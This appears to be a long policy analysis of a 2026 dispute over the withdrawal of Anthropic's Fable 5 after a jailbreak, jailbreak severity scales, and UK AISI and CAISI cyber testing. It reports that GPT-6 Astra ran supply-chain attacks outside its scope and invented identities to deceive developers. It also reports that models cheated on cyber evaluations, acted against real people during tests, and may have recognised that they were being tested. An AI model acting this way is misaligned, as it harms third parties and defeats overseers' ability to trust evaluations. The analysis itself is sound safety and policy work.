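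Moussouris's description helps explain why the two sides could interpret the same output differently. To check that a repair works, a programmer has to try what it is supposed to prevent, so a good test script is close to a demonstration of the attack. Moussouris stressed that people had to carry out several manual steps to turn the model's answers into test scripts. Anthropic later wrote that in one case the model itself had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which seems to go slightly further than what she described.

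Moussouris is well qualified to judge a paper like this. She set up bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She may be right about what the paper contained, but her assessment is one person's reading of one document that the affected company chose to show her. She does not report running the technique herself, and she couldn't assess anything the government may have received from elsewhere. She also already had a settled view of export controls, having spent years negotiating exemptions from them for defensive security work.

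Her review did not persuade the administration either. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether a small model can find a particular flaw, but a review settles an argument only if both sides accept the reviewer, and Anthropic alone had chosen her.

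Amazon's study could allow a better check. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave their material to Mythos and an Opus model as well as to Fable 5. Comparing the results would show whether Fable 5 did anything the older Opus model could not, on tests that Anthropic had not run. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published those results.

### Whether an easy success predicts a hard one

The government's defenders can accept Anthropic's comparison and still think the bypass was dangerous. Kahn points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. The flaws in Amazon's test were easy, but an attacker would use the technique on software that nobody had checked.

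Whether the technique would work on difficult flaws depends on what the classifier reacts to. Anthropic wants to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow much of the rest. But a request to examine a file looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only Mythos 5 would notice. The classifier has to estimate the difficulty, probably from the answer, which is hard even for a person. If the technique succeeded because the exchange looked like ordinary maintenance, it might also have worked on a difficult flaw.

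Some official claims about the bypass were less precise. Sacks said that it broke the barrier between Fable 5 and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Any bypass of Fable 5 reaches Mythos in one sense, because the two products share one underlying model, but this does not show that the model used abilities that weaker models lack.

An easy success also might not carry over to harder attacks. Mythos became notable because it could link several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without help. Such an attack takes many steps, most of which look much less like maintenance, and each gives the classifier and the monitoring staff another chance to notice. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but does not say whether its staff tried it on harder flaws.

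Later tests of Fable 5 offer some reassurance. The research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each model on its leaderboard, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). No attack on Fable 5 was universal, which FAR.AI defined as working on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. But an attack that worked on half of all hacking requests would not have met that threshold. FAR.AI also almost certainly tested the version with the new classifier rather than the one Amazon had broken, because the results came out on 29 July.

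A test that finds no problems can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well in FAR.AI's tests, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made the model help with cyberattacks. Franco (2026) led an automated attack campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and concluded that even the most thoroughly tested models can be jailbroken by sustained attacks.

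Testers could check the government's worry directly by running the technique on Fable 5 against flaws of increasing difficulty, from those every model finds to those only Mythos 5 finds, and comparing the results with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The bypass was minor if the jailbroken Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8 on the harder flaws. If it matched Mythos 5 on them, the government had good reason to be alarmed, however trivial Amazon's examples were. Nobody has published such a test. It would have taken longer than the few hours officials and Amodei spent on the phone, but Anthropic and the government had more than two weeks afterwards.

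### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor mainly because of the company's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

According to the open letter, the safeguards were so aggressive that security workers joked about them on launch day. Independent evaluators told *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that they could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. This makes it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims about Fable 5, because they may end up measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

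Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches behaviour in the margin but not the behaviour the company most wants to block. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks go further. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June, including Amazon's, was minor.

That fits the vulnerability finding reasonably well. Under the categories Anthropic published in July, finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, and Fable 5 blocks much of this work only as a precaution. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, with no exception for exploits that other models can also write. A short demonstration is far from a finished weapon, and Haiku 4.5 could produce it, which suggests it was simple. But by Anthropic's own categories, at least one of the answers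 may have been beyond the margin.

Anthropic also set these boundaries itself and published the detailed version after the event. If it had published that version before the launch, an outsider could have classified Amazon's finding without relying on the company's judgement.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless but trained the new classifier to stop it anyway. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, so the figure is still the company's own claim.

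The meaning of the 99% figure depends on what Anthropic counted as a case, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or how far they departed from Amazon's wording. Blocking 99% of attempts with a known technique also does not mean a 99% chance of stopping a determined person, who will try something slightly different after being blocked. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and a user who sets off the classifier dozens of times should attract attention.

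Anthropic gives no rate for the extra false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Even a low rate could affect a lot of people, because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical case where 100 of one million coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly 99 of every 100 flagged requests would be innocent.

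Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that it had. Programmers whose work sets off the classifier get Opus 4.8 instead, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her earlier claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was too strong if Anthropic's figure is accurate. But the repair works by refusing more of the ordinary maintenance she had said it would affect. On Anthropic's own account of the risk, users lost some useful help for very little extra safety. The patch makes more sense if the technique might have worked on harder flaws.

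### A scale for jailbreaks

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. To address this, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

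An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results to get a level.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability only | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
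| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

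In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would score above zero for capability gain, but the same output would score zero today because the baseline has changed. A CJS score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. The score also goes out of date. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, a jailbreak that would justify withdrawing a model in June might not justify keeping it offline in December.

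If Anthropic's comparison is sound, Amazon's finding showed no capability gain and rates CJS-0. If an assessor gave it even one point for gain, the other axes would also affect the rating. It would score well above zero on breadth, because the technique worked on more than one flaw, and on discoverability, because reporters had described it publicly within days. The manual steps would lower its score for ease of weaponization. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the finding from CJS-0 to a rating that needs an urgent response.

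The scale also has the same weakness as the comparison test. An assessor who looks only at easy examples will find no capability gain and stop before considering how widely the technique works. The draft would be stronger if it required assessors to try a technique on hard tasks before scoring it zero.

Moussouris argued that the model should be left alone because nobody could properly fix the behaviour. Under the draft scheme, however, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's level. The draft leaves unclear whether this could raise the level of a finding whose scoring had already stopped at zero.

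### Who sets the score

Anthropic's draft doesn't assign the scoring to an independent body. Researchers can send suspected jailbreaks to the company through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and the company reviews them. This is practical because its staff can see the full logs and run the model without safeguards. But the company also has a stake in the score. A low score means no emergency and less reason to tell the government, since the company has promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks. After June, the company might also lose the product if the score is high.

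The choice of baseline also leaves the company room for judgement. Five of the eight models in the exploit comparison were Anthropic's own, so its earlier releases helped make the new finding look harmless. Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak has also varied. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Its July draft defines a jailbreak as any unusual prompting that gets past the safeguards, even if it provides no gain. Under the stricter definition given to SecurityWeek, Amazon's technique might not be a jailbreak.

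The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, much as it would if software makers graded their own flaws. It suggests using an outside body such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author has a stake in this recommendation because he is a founding member of the OWASP project, but AI companies do have a conflict of interest when their own scale rates their models.

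His other criticism is based on the history of CVSS, the system that rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and moved to a method that considers such factors. Jailbreak scores could have the same problem. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls live computer systems than against a customer service chatbot, and none of the four axes measures this difference.

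In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware describes it as strikingly like Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The framework again has four axes, now scored from zero to three, and a baseline that moves as other tools improve. A score of zero means that ordinary security procedures should deal with the jailbreak, though the forum stresses that it may still be harmful.

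Under the new version, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, a three, if it lets the model carry out attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards. Nobody has published a similar comparison with Mythos 5 for Amazon's technique. Scoring a jailbreak this way requires access to the model with its safeguards off, which in most cases only the developer or a government tester has.

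The companies being rated still control the rating scale. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum is taking comments until 21 December, and Tom's Hardware reports that the forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

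## What government testers have measured

UK AISI and CAISI can run tests that most outsiders cannot, because AI companies voluntarily give them versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. Without that access, even professional testers who tried Fable 5 in June could not easily tell which model was answering them, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Both institutes have mostly used their access to measure hacking ability, and they have published much more detailed figures on that than on how well safeguards hold.

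### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI gives models two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag task, which tests one skill, the model has to break into one system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, to prove it got in. In a cyber range, the model has to work its way through a simulated network of machines, software and weaknesses as an intruder would.

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. It has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

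Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before. Cooling Tower includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

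In ten attempts, a model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily score three on one occasion and six on another, so the improvement on The Last Ones may be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, which is awkward for any government that approves or bans a model by name, because the company can change what the name refers to.

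OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's conclusion that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. This weakens the case for treating one company's model as uniquely dangerous, at least for the abilities this range tests.

The range is also easier to attack than a real target, because nobody defends it and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The April results led UK AISI to conclude only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

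To run such a test, the institute needs more than an ordinary account from a company. OpenAI has described one UK AISI evaluation in which the testers told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and which systems were off limits. The testers gave the agents live internet access so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model to measure its underlying ability. Live access is also risky. During one routine evaluation, AISI found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

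AISI has found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, by reaching the flag through a route the rules don't allow. Its staff review the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, so that cheating does not inflate the score.

### How quickly the results go out of date

UK AISI also tracks the trend. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter tasks, and has timed experts on over a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

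In November 2025 the institute estimated that this figure was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a rate at which the figure would grow almost sixfold in a year. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though it could not tell whether they marked the start of a new one.

This test is nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which the institute keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the calculation no longer works.

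A government that wants to withdraw models above a certain level of hacking ability would have to update that level often, because a score that only one model reached in April may be common by the end of the year.

### A network built to resist attack

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route to the goal. For a harder range, Zero Energy, UK AISI built a network that was meant to be secure, with no planted route, and tested whether a model could find a way through it. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*.

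Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build, and that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

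Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The gap between the two Astra models and Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

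Zero Energy was less secure than its builders intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The testers had also turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in their simulation. Automatic defences were running, but no security staff were watching, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

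Other features of the test probably made it understate the danger. The models worked alone, and UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve their results. The institute describes the measured performance as a minimum. Haigh also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

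GPT-6.2 Astra had been on general sale for about two weeks when the institute published its results. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). That is a fair reply to the concern that the public can now do this for $50. But safeguards matter more when the unprotected model is stronger, and Zero Energy did not test them. UK AISI ran only OpenAI's models on this range, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 compares.

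### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026 UK AISI published a different kind of test, measuring what a model does without instructions to do harm. The testers gave GPT-6 Astra a security exercise with a defined scope and counted how often it attacked software outside that scope. They focused on supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The whole environment was simulated, and the model's cyber classifiers were off.

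Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

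OpenAI judged the same model more favourably, writing in its system card that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both findings could be right, because a model could behave better on average but worse in a rare, dangerous situation. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test, so it focused on situations where trouble was likely, while OpenAI's figure covers a broad range of everyday work. The rare situation probably matters more to a government considering withdrawal, but the government also needs to know how often real users would create it, which the UK test wasn't designed to measure. UK AISI also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it detected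 signs of a simulation.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The classifiers must therefore also catch dangerous actions that the model takes when no user is trying to trick it, as happened in these runs. The hours a human attacker needs to find a jailbreak would be a poor measure of whether the classifiers can do this.

### Measuring the safeguards

When UK AISI tests safeguards against misuse, its specialists record how long they take to find a jailbreak. Testers can measure how broadly the jailbreak works by trying it on a varied set of harmful requests.

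The institute summarised two years of such testing in December 2025. Its specialists found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. On this evidence, a government that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would have had to withdraw all the systems tested. But safeguards were improving. Over several generations of models, the time the specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, though protection still varied widely between systems.

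Expert hours are a rough measure, because they depend on the attackers' skill and on how much the company has told them about its defences. These estimates also become less useful once software can do much of the searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A test of safeguards also needs to count false alarms, because a classifier that blocked every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Testers measure the false-alarm rate by sending the model a large sample of harmless requests and counting how many it refuses or passes to a weaker model. The sample has to resemble what people really ask, so the best source is the company, which keeps the logs. Neither institute appears to have published a false-alarm rate for Fable 5.

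After a company repairs a flaw, testers can repeat the original attack on the old and new versions. They should then try variations, because a classifier may have learned to detect the reported wording but not the underlying trick. Rerunning the harmless requests shows whether the new version wrongly blocks more of them. CAISI did at least part of this for Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

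Those are Anthropic's words for CAISI's opinion. CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement, and Anthropic does not give the hours spent testing, the methods used or a false-alarm rate. If Anthropic reported the opinion accurately, it is awkward for the Commerce Department. Fable 5 still had the pre-repair safeguards when Lutnick signed the order, so his own department's testers had examined the defences that Amazon got past and still thought them exceptional. Amazon's technique could have worked against strong safeguards, since these also have gaps, but then a gap alone would be a weak reason for taking the model away from everyone.

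An earlier CAISI test shows that a flaw can be more serious than it first appears. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user on the web. Early access helped CAISI's experts understand the system, and they later found two security flaws in the released version. At first they believed neither flaw was useful to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time.

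These flaws could have let an outsider take over someone else's session, which is a different problem from a user misusing the model. Still, skilled government testers initially thought a serious weakness was harmless. Anthropic argued within hours of the first calls that the Amazon bypass was minor, and a judgement that early could have been wrong even if made in good faith.

### How much the model helps a person

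The main dispute in June was over marginal uplift, which neither a cyber range nor a count of jailbreak hours measures directly. The most direct method is to give one group the model and another group only the tools they already have, then compare what they achieve. This is slow and expensive, and for the most dangerous tasks the testers have to find a safe substitute. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

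Testing with a fixed set of questions is much cheaper. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. The answer to each question has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, which generally got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got around 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dual use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

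DualChem tests both a model's knowledge and its safeguards by measuring how often it correctly answers questions it should be cautious about answering. A correct answer may still be no use to a novice who can't do the laboratory work.

On 24 November 2026 CAISI, by then under its new name, asked the public to comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The US government was still consulting on how to measure uplift five months after shutting down two models in a dispute about it.

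### How far open-weight models trail

Withdrawing a hosted model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by testing two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched each to the earlier hosted model with the most similar score and counted the months between their releases.

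UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the range. UK AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has few ranges and many short tasks.

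Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down, and the open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for a lower success rate.

UK AISI stressed that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large steps forward. The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave an early indication. Moonshot made it available on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

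On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, and the two best US models had finished six and seven in ten. The testers also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. It contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. At the most serious stage, where attackers can run their own code on the target, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws and the best models succeeded on 20.

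How far Kimi K3 trails depends on the result used. It finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Its average of 17 steps is close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On the hardest part of ExploitBench, it had not begun to catch up. The comparison is also preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to some of their tests.

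The two institutes tested the US models with safeguards off and noted that the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Someone trying to break into a network may get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses, so comparing raw ability probably overstates the extra danger from the public US models as long as their safeguards hold.

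CAISI had already evaluated Chinese models on its own. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but less capable than the leading US models. It was only a modest improvement, especially in hacking and mathematics, on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested earlier. CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports, and according to Independent en Español, Congress began asking why in August.

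UK AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Withdrawing a hosted model keeps its abilities from attackers for some months at most, and only if no other hosted model offers them. It also takes the model away from defenders when it is most useful to them.

### What officials can learn, and how fast

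Officials had enough time in the hours before Lutnick signed the June order to confirm that the bypass worked, and perhaps to try the same tasks on a few other models. Most other questions take longer to answer, and several require versions of the model that only the company can provide.

| Question | Access the testers need | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reported jailbreak work? | The exact prompts and the released model | Hours |
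| Can other available models produce the same output? | The reported tasks and accounts with the other models | Probably a day or two |
| Does the jailbreak also work on harder or different tasks? | The prompts, the released model and a set of tasks of known difficulty | Probably days; one UK AISI team needed about two to extend a method to some longer tasks |
| What can the model do without safeguards? | A version with the classifiers off and a test hard enough to challenge it | 15 to 43 hours for a typical Zero Energy run, after five months to build the range |
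| How hard is it to find a universal jailbreak? | The safeguards as released and accounts that the company won't close | Several expert hours for some past models; open-ended if the testers find nothing |
| Does a repair stop the technique and its variations? | The old and new safeguards | Probably days |
| How much harmless work does the repair block? | A realistic sample of ordinary requests, usually from the company | Probably days |
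| How far behind are open-weight models? | The open-weight model and unrestricted versions of the leading hosted ones | One week for the preliminary test of Kimi K3 |
| Does the model attack targets that nobody told it to attack? | A version with the classifiers off and a convincing simulation of the internet | Probably weeks, mostly to build the simulation |
| How much does the model help a person? | Volunteers of known skill, some with the model and some without | Probably weeks or months |

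## What government testing cannot settle

No test of a model can answer some of the questions that divided officials and Anthropic in June. Other questions stayed open because the testing agencies are small, need the companies' cooperation and had only a few days. Congress could fix these problems with money and legal powers.

### Why finding no jailbreak proves little

A tester can prove that a universal jailbreak exists by producing one, but proving that none exists would require ruling out every possible way of prompting the model. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and a real attack can be a long conversation with files attached. Testers can try only a sample, so when they find no universal jailbreak, they need a further argument to conclude that the attacks they didn't try would also fail.

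A test in which every attempt fails can put an upper limit on the success rate if every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest *p* consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. At 0.3%, someone whose software makes 10,000 attempts would get through about 30 times.

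FAR.AI's tests of Fable 5 come fairly close to meeting the conditions, because FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its attacks at random and none was universal. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of the attacks it could have assembled this way would be universal. The figure doesn't cover attacks built from tricks that FAR.AI had not thought of.

The conditions don't hold when people search for jailbreaks on purpose, because they learn from each refusal and their later attempts are more likely to work. They also tend to try variations on a few ideas. If a thousand attempts contain only a dozen distinct ones, the effective value of *n* is closer to 12, and a run with no successes is then compatible with a success rate of about 22%. An attacker needs only one success, and once somebody posts a working method online, the success rate for everyone else jumps from almost zero to almost 100%. The formula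 requires a number of trials, so it can't use the thousands of hours of testing that Anthropic reported before the launch.

By the end of 2025, UK AISI's specialists had got past the safeguards of every system they tested, which should make officials even more cautious. Suppose officials are therefore 95% sure, before testing, that a new model has a universal jailbreak, and think their testers have a 70% chance of finding one if it exists. If the testers find none, officials should still be about 85% sure that the model has one (0.285 ÷ 0.335). These numbers are invented, but the conclusion changes much only if the testers are almost certain to find any jailbreak that exists.

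Officials learn from a clean test that people of known skill failed to break a model's safeguards after a known amount of effort. They can use that result to compare two models or to argue that most criminals would give up, but not to promise that the safeguards will hold.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

Capability evaluations have a similar weakness. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Specialists call the second case under-elicitation. UK AISI warned about one common cause in a July briefing, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Developers and policymakers may underestimate a model if they evaluate it on a small computing budget, so they should always read a result alongside that budget.

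In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the institute raised the token budget for simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million, and the models' results improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no extra skill to get this improvement. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service that paid for more tokens than the testers used might therefore get better results from the same model.

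A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test in about 13% of the conversations in its automated safety audits. This is a minimum, since a model can notice a test without saying so. Both models are now old.

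A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested does little to undermine a simple jailbreak check, because exploit code either works or it doesn't. It matters much more when testers want to know how a model behaves when nobody asks it to do harm, as in UK AISI's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves well because it has detected a simulation may behave differently on a customer's network.

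Models can also score too high for a test to measure their limits, and this now happens on even the hardest tests. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, but by the same calculation used for clean runs, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 22%. A perfect score also can't show how much harder a network the model could have beaten.

Testers may also measure the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that earlier tests of a flight-booking agent checked only whether it had booked the right flight. An agent could pass and still have made a huge mistake along the way. There is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in cases that simple. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has published a paper arguing that evaluators should state the statistical model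 they use to interpret a score. This would at least show officials which assumptions they accept when they rely on the score.

### From a test result to real harm

Even an accurate result only shows how a model performs in a test environment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts The Last Ones, a test range that nobody defends, with an actual attack in the week of the Kimi K3 results. Hugging Face fought off OpenAI models that were trying to hack into it, but this took real effort and the help of open-weight models. Nobody knows how much such a defence would change scores on the range.

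Jailbreak-resistance scores mean far less for open-weight models than for hosted ones. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that the result covers only attacks made through prompts, which are not the only way to bypass an open-weight model's safeguards.

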